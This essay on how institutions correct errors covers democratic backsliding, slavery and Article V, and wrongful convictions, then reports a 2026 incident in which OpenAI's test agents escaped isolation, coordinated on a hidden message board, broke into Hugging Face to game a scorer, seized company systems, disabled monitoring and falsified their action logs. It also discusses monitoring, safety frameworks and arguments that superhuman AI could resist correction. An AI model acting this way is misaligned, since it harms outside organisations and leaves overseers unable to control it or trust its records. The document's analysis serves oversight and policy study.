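The timing of the measurement also makes recoveries look more successful. V-Dem's researchers count a recovery as ending in the last year a country was still improving, which is usually when it looks best. Other political scientists examined democracies that had broken down and returned since 1994, and found that nearly 90% failed to hold their regained level for five years. The two findings are compatible because countries often regain their earlier level of democracy and then slip again.

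*U-turns* (Nord and Lindberg, V-Dem Institute, 2025) covers only the 99 declines in democracy that began in democratic countries between 1900 and 2023. Roughly 80% ended in breakdown, and only nine stopped short of it. In 46% of the 99, democracy broke down and then came back. Successful recoveries usually began within four to six years of the start of the decline, about one electoral term. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its old level after a decline lasting more than ten years. By then the ruler has had time to appoint most of the judges and election officials who might otherwise have stopped him.

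Nord and Lindberg attribute most of the recent reversals of democratic decline to some mix of independent courts, fair election authorities, protests and a united opposition. Legislatures can do very little once a decline has begun. In Brazil in 2022, nine parties backed Lula da Silva against President Jair Bolsonaro, so voters who wanted Bolsonaro out had one obvious candidate. Bitter party loyalties make such alliances harder, and Chong and Gradstein, in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, find that polarization destabilises democracies more than it does autocracies.

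Recent results are worse than the long-run averages. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025 and 18 were becoming more democratic. Ten of the 18 were U-turns, among them Brazil, Poland and Mauritius. But 20 of the 44 were losing democratic gains they had made recently. Poland's new government has found some of its predecessor's changes hard to undo, and the country is still less democratic than it was in 2015. Zambia, the opening example of a U-turn in the 2024 paper, had fallen back into autocracy by 2025.

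The United States shows how quickly such a verdict can change. In January 2025, Nord and Lindberg listed it with Brazil and Poland as a democracy that had recently resisted breakdown. Fourteen months later, for the first time in over 50 years, the *Democracy Report* no longer classed it as a liberal democracy, largely because Congress and other bodies had become much weaker checks on the president. Its election scores had not fallen, but V-Dem updates some of them only in years with national elections. Lindberg therefore said the 2026 midterms would be a critical test of the quality of US elections.

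All these scores are expert judgements, and thousands of experts who read the same newspapers can make the same mistake. The scores are more reliable for coups and cancelled elections than for small changes in a single year.

### Slavery and Article V

Harari's main example of political self-correction is the abolition of slavery by constitutional amendment. Under Article V of the US Constitution, two thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment. Two thirds of the state legislatures can also call for a convention to propose one, but no amendment has ever been proposed that way. Three quarters of the states must then ratify the amendment, which today means 38 of 50. The 13 least populated states, which have under 5% of the population between them, could therefore block any amendment.

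Members of Congress have introduced more than 11,000 constitutional amendments. Congress has sent 33 to the states, and the states have ratified 27, ten of them together in 1791. The latest took effect in 1992, but Congress had proposed it in 1789. The states have ratified no amendment that Congress proposed after 1971.

In 1860, slavery was legal in 15 of the 33 states. A constitutional amendment needs ratification by three quarters of the states, so if all 15 had refused to abolish slavery, an amendment would have needed the votes of 45 free states. That would have required a Union of 60 states, more than the country has ever had. Enslaved people could not vote, but until the Civil War the Constitution counted three fifths of them in allotting House seats, which gave slave states more power to keep them enslaved.

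The amendment procedure almost made slavery harder to abolish. In early 1861, as southern states were leaving the Union, Congress approved an amendment that would have prohibited any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant.

The Civil War killed roughly 700,000 soldiers. It also removed most of the members of Congress who would have voted against the Thirteenth Amendment, because the Confederate states had left. Even so, the House rejected the amendment in June 1864 and passed it in January 1865 with only two votes to spare. By December, 27 of the 36 states had ratified it, exactly the number required. Eight of those were former Confederate states whose new governments were in power because the Union had won.

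The Thirteenth Amendment is poor evidence that the United States corrected its own worst error, because abolitionists had noticed and reported the wrong for decades and it took an army to force the country to admit it. The repair made through Article V was still valuable, since Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation was a wartime order that did not cover the loyal slave states, and a later president or court might have undone it. The amendment made abolition national and very hard to reverse, but it allowed forced labour as a punishment for crime, and southern states soon leased convicts to private employers.

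In 1833, Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies by an ordinary act of Parliament, which needed no supermajority. Parliament paid the owners £20 million, so they lost less by giving in. The enslaved people received nothing. The bargain was shabby, but it ended slavery in those colonies without a civil war, and the act passed 32 years before the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States.

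Amendments under Article V of the U.S. Constitution have peacefully corrected errors that hurt people who could vote. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, banned the sale of alcohol. By the early 1930s, voters could see the bootleggers for themselves, and governments wanted the tax revenue they had lost. The states repealed the ban in 1933.

### Wrongful convictions

Courts can sometimes protect people whom a majority ignores, including prisoners. They also hear civil claims, such as lawsuits against AI companies, but how well they correct their own mistakes is easier to measure in criminal cases.

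Nobody has a test for innocence that a court could apply to every prisoner. If one existed, juries would use it at trial. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, instead studied death sentences because those cases attract the most scrutiny. Between 1973 and 2004, American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death. By the end of 2004, the authorities had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%.

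That percentage underestimates how many were innocent. Some of the 7,482 had arrived on death row only recently, and more than a third had their death sentences reduced to prison terms, usually life. Lawyers and judges work hard on a case while an execution is possible, but most turn to other prisoners once that threat is gone.

Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research that allows for patients who leave a study early. They asked what share of prisoners the courts would exonerate if everyone stayed under threat of execution. If *n*₁ prisoners are under threat in the first period and *d*₁ of them win exoneration, and so on for later periods, the share is:

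1 − (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

Suppose 1,000 people enter death row and courts exonerate 10 in the first decade. At the end of that decade, 500 others move to life sentences, leaving 490. Courts exonerate 10 of those in the second decade. The simple count is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The formula gives 1 − 0.99 × (480/490), or about 3%, because it assumes that courts would have exonerated the people who left at the same rate as those who stayed.

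With the real figures, the share after 21 years was 4.1%, with a margin of error from 2.8% to 5.2%. Gross and colleagues regard this as a minimum, because courts fail to identify some innocent prisoners even after 21 years of scrutiny. Judges and governors also tend to lift a death sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, so the prisoners who left death row were probably innocent more often than those who stayed. A few exonerated prisoners may be guilty, which would make the estimate too high, but Gross and colleagues think such cases are too rare to matter much.

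At a rate of 4.1%, about 300 of the 7,482 defendants sentenced to death were innocent, and the courts had found fewer than half of them. Gross and colleagues consider it almost certain that several of the people executed since 1977 were innocent. They think most of the other innocent defendants who haven't been cleared will spend their lives in prison, with no one still examining their cases. Glynn Simmons served 48 years before a judge declared him innocent in 2023. An Oklahoma court had sentenced him to death in 1975 for a murder in a liquor shop, and his sentence became life imprisonment two years later. Prosecutors had withheld a police report that cast doubt on the witness who identified him.

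His case was extreme, but exoneration is usually slow. The death-row prisoners in Gross's data waited about ten years on average. The National Registry of Exonerations, which records cases of every kind, found that people exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of more than 13 years to wrongful imprisonment.

Wrongful convictions can survive appeal partly because appeal courts mostly consider whether the trial followed the rules. They seldom hear the witnesses again, so a jury, an appeal court and a governor can all rely on the same false testimony. DNA testing was so effective because it brought in evidence that had not passed through the police or the original witnesses. Prosecutors also have an incentive to leave old cases alone. A prosecutor who reopens one may have to admit that his office jailed an innocent man, while one who doesn't seldom faces consequences, since American law protects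 prosecutors from damages claims over how they conduct a trial.

### Which political errors last

*Reflections on Chapter 6 of Harari's Nexus*, from the Philosophics blog, criticizes Harari for defending the democratic process that led to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invasion is a useful test of whether elections correct political errors. In October 2004 the American government's own inspectors reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the war began. A month later voters re-elected President George W. Bush. They turned against his party in 2006, when the war was going badly and many more Americans had died in it. Voters reacted more to American losses than to the original mistake, and their votes could not undo the deaths the war had already caused.

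Elections and amendments are best at correcting errors like Prohibition, where the damage is visible, falls on people who can vote and stops when the policy does. Some harmful laws last longer because repealing them takes effort, but a sunset clause avoids this by making a law expire on a fixed date. Far worse errors can last for generations when the victims have no vote, as with slavery, or when few people have a reason to look for the error, as with a prisoner serving life. Rulers who take over the courts and the election authorities are a separate danger, because the voters they harm may have only one electoral term to stop them.

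Iraqis could not vote in the 2004 U.S. election. People outside the United States who rely on an American AI system cannot vote there either, so if it harms them, they will need another way to hold its maker or the U.S. government accountable.

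## How AI companies and governments have handled errors with AI

AI companies do not face elections, and they test their systems mostly in private. Outsiders usually learn of a fault because the company discloses it or because it harms someone. In July 2026 both happened within a week, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI has since published its own account, outside researchers have investigated, and California has sued, so this serious error can be followed through every step of the correction loop.

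### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that can act with little human direction, for example by running commands on a computer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was measuring how well agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and others on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The company had switched off some usual safeguards so the tests would show the models' full abilities. It relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

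The isolation failed. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

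The direct harm was fairly small. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other models or data that customers use. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers.

### Three warnings in six weeks

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings. On 26 May 2026, agents got onto the internet during a training run. Around that time, an internal team also saw an agent using a message board and going online against the rules.

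On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, installed a rebuilt version with tighter limits and reported the weakness to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day and soon had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

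People at OpenAI noticed that something was wrong at least three times before the break-in, but internal reporting failed. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board on 5 and 6 July, although the staff who handled the June alert had already found it. The leaders therefore had the software repaired but left the agents free to find another way to share what they learned.

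The June decision can fairly be defended. A company that runs thousands of tests gets many alerts, most of them presumably harmless, and the person on call had no precedent for agents organising themselves in this way. This defence is weak for the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, because by then the staff knew that agents had taken over a piece of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to a separate attack, in which agents had gained control of parts of the company's research systems. While investigating it, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after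 the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight weeks after the first warning.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different version, in which OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The two accounts differ on who linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. In both, Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out.

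### What OpenAI admitted and repaired

OpenAI admitted its part within a day of making the connection, much faster than most of the institutions in earlier sections did, but it took longer to publish the details. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed, while OpenAI's own update was seven bullet points. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. In it, the company concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but the report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the warnings.

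By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the research model and related models. Six days later it found one more version that the shutdown had missed, and shut that down too.

Other fixes are meant to last. OpenAI has put more barriers between its test systems and the internet, and it is extending the use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. The most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The 30-minute rule addresses the June mistake most directly, because the test was left running then when nobody was sure.

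OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company's estimate may be right, but OpenAI did not lack alerts in June and early July. The monitors can also fail. The Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

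OpenAI's disclosure also led a competitor, Anthropic, to check its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had got onto the internet during tests and entered the systems of real organisations without permission. A smaller search could easily have missed them. If each incident involved one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 would have had less than a 3% chance of including any of them.

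### An investigation on the company's terms

METR and Redwood had more access than outsiders usually get. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke at some length with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

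OpenAI also had a good deal of control. It set the range of dates and agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover whether the company's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated itself, whether its planned repairs would help or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. METR states that, apart from omissions marked in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

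METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They write that this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. An accident investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh that risk.

Correlated errors were also a problem. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been plainly deceptive. They did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

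The investigation was still useful because it established how many agents had taken part and what they were trying to do, which the public could otherwise have learned only from OpenAI. But it covered noticing the error much better than the later steps. According to The Decoder, METR itself thinks a full investigation should also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the planned countermeasures would work, which could take weeks or months.

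### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 18 weeks after the break-in ended. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct was a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

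The most important allegation concerns disclosure. The state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most a third. The other incidents may have been less serious than the one at Hugging Face, and some may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot judge without a description of each, which the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages.

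OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It points to its technical report, the outside investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's four incidents support OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, but they are not evidence against the charge that OpenAI ignored warnings. A widespread problem is also a reason to investigate more companies.

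A more serious worry is that the suit punishes openness. OpenAI told investigators about the 80 incidents, and its report gives the dates on which its staff missed the warnings. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to write less down. The state could answer that it is suing over OpenAI's partial disclosure, but that may not reassure a company deciding how much to reveal.

The suit seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the computing credits that METR used in six days. A court might instead count each person misled as a violation, which would produce a far larger sum. The orders the state is seeking matter more than either sum because they would make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from unlawful practices, neither of which any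 outsider in this case has yet had the power to require.

### What companies promise in advance

The leading AI companies had adopted written rules for dangerous models well before July 2026. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, cover frontier models, the most capable of their time. A framework sets out what the company will do if a model acquires certain dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. The company decides how much of each ability is too much, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches that level. Reaching the level is a trigger, a condition set in advance that obliges the company to act. It makes sense to set the trigger before anyone has spent a lot of money on the model.

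Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

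Since a revision in April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Clauses that let an AI company drop a safeguard if a competitor does are understandable, but they weaken the promise to keep it. If three companies each make such a promise, one careless company is enough to release the other two. The company that wants to relax its rules also judges whether it has met the conditions for doing so.

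Such a revision corrects an error if new evidence has shown that a safeguard does not work or that a danger was exaggerated. If the promise has only become harder to keep, the company is giving way to competition. By its own argument, Anthropic was mostly doing the latter. But a promise that a company does not expect to keep is also an error, and it is better to withdraw it openly than to break it without saying so.

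The Hugging Face incident exposed a different gap. Safety rules at AI companies have often focused on models that customers will use, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype. OpenAI now says it will also check experimental versions of its models for alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend.

### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise. But Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow only itself.

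On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had slowed down slightly on its own. He writes that the company has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

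*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei on a delay to pretraining. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly for improving the model's alignment and its security against theft. The company had decided to require a higher standard than it then met, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

If that account is right, Anthropic noticed a shortcoming, admitted it and began to repair it before anyone was hurt, which few institutions in the earlier sections managed. The delay also counts against the most cynical reading of the February revision, because Anthropic held back even though it had given up its unconditional promise to do so. However, the company set the new standard itself and will decide when it has met it, unless its outside evaluators gain a say in that decision.

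The effect on the pace of AI is probably small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's model suggests that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The main reason is that research continues during the delay, so the next model starts training later but with better methods.

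The other measures could matter more if Anthropic kept them up. The group estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes requiring by law, would delay it by about two months. All these figures come from a model of future events, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

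Anthropic delayed training so that it could protect the model and train it better. Six weeks of that work might prevent a theft or a serious fault even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, so that estimate is also the wrong measure of whether the delay was worthwhile. It does show that such a delay gives governments and other companies hardly any extra time to prepare.

Critics doubt Amodei's larger strategy, a "race to the top" in which he hopes competitors will copy good safety practices. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators is some evidence that practices spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is also racing to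 build superintelligence and so pushes its competitors to go faster. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and if he is right, copying them would not be enough.

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale can withstand losing six weeks much more easily than losing two years.

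### Washington changes course

Amodei wants the law to do what companies will not do on their own. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and government power to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. American policy has not moved steadily in that direction.

In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked an order by his predecessor, Joe Biden, that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump had campaigned against the order, and no new finding about those reports came with his decision.

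Seventeen months later the same administration partly reversed itself. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

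*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice. This description is persuasive because if officials can take a product off the market when they are unhappy with it, a sensible company will seek their approval first, even if cooperation is voluntary under the order.

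Licensing can be reasonable. Medicines and aircraft need approval, and correcting errors in time requires the power to halt a product. But under an ordinary licensing law, a company knows what standard it has to meet, how long a decision should take and where it can appeal. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration would not disclose how its system works.

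That secrecy makes the withdrawal of Anthropic's models hard to classify. If officials had found a real danger and the company removed it within 19 days, this was one of the quickest corrections in the record. If they had misjudged the danger, returning the models corrected the government's mistake. The government may also have wanted to show the company that it was in charge. To judge between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the officials had found and what changed before 1 July. Amodei, whose company has an interest in the matter, wants any power to block models to be bound by a defined procedure that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replies that disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but he would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

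Early access would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The framework covers models shortly before release, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

### Europe postpones its rules

The European Union took the opposite route and passed a detailed law, the AI Act, in 2024. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Heavier duties, including managing risks, keeping records and making sure that a person can oversee the system, cover "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants or assessing people for credit. These were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that they apply by December 2027 for most such uses and by August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

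The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were late. The law requires companies to make their systems accurate and robust, and the standards are supposed to explain how to show compliance. Enforcing these requirements without the standards might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. On this view, the Commission noticed an unrealistic timetable and corrected it.

Companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the Commission had become more worried about Europe falling behind the United States and China. The standards really were late, so the postponement isn't proof of regulatory capture, even though it suited industry. But the standards still have to be finished. If the delay was mainly a correction to the timetable, they should be ready and the duties should apply by the end of 2027. A second postponement would suggest that the timetable was never the main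 problem.

The delay harms people who take no part in these negotiations. If a faulty system rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant will lack the legal protection that was due to start in 2026, and will probably never know it.

### Failures that better design can fix

It would help to know which of these failures come from badly designed institutions and which come from AI itself. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI:

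- software that advises American judges on sentencing
- the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical AI
- the EU's AI Act
- international nuclear inspection, as an analogy
- the British government's AI safety institute
- the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies

He orders them by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers. He then rates each one as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six qualities from political theory, for 36 ratings in all. One quality is legitimacy, which requires officials to give reasons that the people affected could accept. Another is non-domination, which requires those people to have a real chance to contest a decision. A third is corrigibility, which here means that outsiders have the power to correct or stop the system.

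Sentencing software is one of the simpler cases. The best-known program, COMPAS, predicts whether a defendant will offend again, and researchers found it only slightly more accurate than untrained volunteers. Its maker keeps the method secret, so defendants cannot properly challenge their scores. Rost rates legitimacy and non-domination as strained, but corrigibility as adequate, because a Wisconsin court limited how judges may use the program and several places have restricted or dropped such tools. Requiring the maker to disclose the method and giving defendants a right to contest their scores would fix most of the remaining problems.

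The FDA does better on accountability, which Rost rates as strong. It had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with AI by early 2025, and it can recall a product or withdraw its approval. Most of these devices do one narrow job that its reviewers can still assess. It had not yet authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, so its procedures are untested on these harder cases.

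Disclosure helps less when models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, as recent models can. An inspector could have complete access and still draw the wrong conclusion. AI may also become part of the oversight. Across the six cases, Rost finds that corrigibility and resilience to shocks depend more on good institutional design, while legitimacy and non-domination are more consistently strained.

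He offers his findings as hypotheses for other researchers to test. He devised the qualities and made all the ratings himself, and the six cases cannot show which of his two explanations is right. Companies' voluntary commitments may be weak because frontier models are hard to understand, or simply because the companies wrote them that way.

The Hugging Face incident is a rough test, and some of it fits his account of the difficult end. The agents studied ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsified passages. METR also had to rely on one of the models under investigation to read the evidence.

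But Rost says that a frontier case in which ordinary secrecy was the obstacle would count against his pattern, and much of this case looks like that. OpenAI could describe the 80 incidents if it chose to, or if a court ordered it to. The worst mistakes before the attack were also of a kind that hospitals and nursing homes make with much simpler technology. A monitoring tool worked, and people understood a good part of what it had found, but the information did not reach those who could have stopped the tests.

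That is fairly encouraging for now, since rules about who must be told about an alert and who may stop a test can be improved without solving any deep problem in computer science. It is less encouraging for later models, if they become so good at hiding their actions that the tool never raises an alert.

| Step | Break-in at Hugging Face | Anthropic's training delay | Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | EU's high-risk duties |
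|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who noticed** | OpenAI staff saw early signs; Hugging Face found the break-in | Anthropic | US officials, if there was a fault | European Commission and industry |
| **Who reported it** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Amodei | Unclear | European Commission |
| **Who admitted what** | OpenAI admitted its role and some missed signals | Anthropic admitted falling short of its new standard | Unclear | The Commission admitted that standards were late |
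| **What was repaired** | Test systems, monitoring and rules for pausing | Security and alignment work under way | Unclear; the models returned | The timetable |
| **How long it took** | Eight weeks from first warning to disclosure | At least six weeks | 19 days | Up to 16 months' delay for most uses |

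## Whether AI leaves institutions the time and the means to correct

OpenAI took eight weeks to get from its first warning to a public disclosure, and the break-in at Hugging Face did fairly little damage in that time. Some writers argue that nobody will have eight weeks to respond to a later error with AI. Others argue that people who rely on AI will lose the skill, independence and bargaining power they need to correct anything, however much time they have.

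### Why there may be no time

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many jobs, buildings and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission thought the worst problem with the motor car was dust from untarred roads. People had built their towns around driving before they started to worry about smog.

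Forecasts of AI fit the first half of the dilemma. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, published a forecast of the years up to 2026. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that his predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", while those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded this, and a legislature is unlikely to predict the social effects more accurately than he did.

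Because nobody can foresee the harm a new technology will do, Collingridge advised people to choose options they can easily reverse. A hospital, for example, might keep using its old method alongside new scanning software. This advice helps only if people can still reverse their choice after the first serious mistake.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies for which one failure would be too many. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are helpful technologies, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make at home from simple materials.

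Suppose that 800 people in the world, about one in ten million, would use such a bomb, and that the police have a 99% chance of stopping each of them. The chance that they stop all 800 is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03%, even though a 99% success rate is far better than hospitals or journals achieve with their own errors. For a 90% chance of stopping everyone, the police could miss only about one person in 7,600.

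Bostrom thinks a world like this could survive only with much stronger global governance and preventive policing, perhaps including constant surveillance. He acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse such powers. Citizens would also find it very hard to correct the errors of an institution strong enough to prevent every first mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply similar reasoning to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can be sure what goals a system has acquired. While a system is weak, its developers can find a bad goal and retrain it. A superhuman system with a bad goal could stop them from doing so. The developers' methods therefore have to work on the first superhuman system, although they can practise only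 on weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but cannot bring back for repairs.

This argument holds even if executives aren't greedy and regulators aren't timid. Suppose a company's training methods produce 20 dangerous faults, of which 15 show up in weak systems and 5 appear only in a system capable of hiding them. If the company repairs every fault it can see, it will have a perfect record, but its first superhuman system will still have the other five.

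Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a fairly sharp line between systems that people can correct and systems that they can't. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, some of the five faults should show up early, in systems strong enough to misbehave but too weak to get away with it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were arguably such systems. But early signs give people more time only if they are willing to stop when they see them, and OpenAI's staff restarted the tests even after finding agents in control of company software.

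### The case that AI will spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will have much longer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limits: inventing a method, such as the language model, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. In slides for a talk, Narayanan lists some of these limits, including the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably, and the time it takes to change laws and workplaces. Factory owners, for example, had to reorganise their factories before they gained much from electric motors.

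If this is right, the second half of Collingridge's dilemma is much milder for AI, because harm will become visible while most of society can still manage without the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing many parts of society to absorb and repair damage that nobody predicted. They reject nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They add that governments that don't invest in resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

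Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and think that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. Their critics at the AI Futures Project dispute their forecast at almost every point. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that advanced AI will spread quickly once it exists, that its progress has no strict speed limits, and that people cannot safely control AI systems that do not share human goals.

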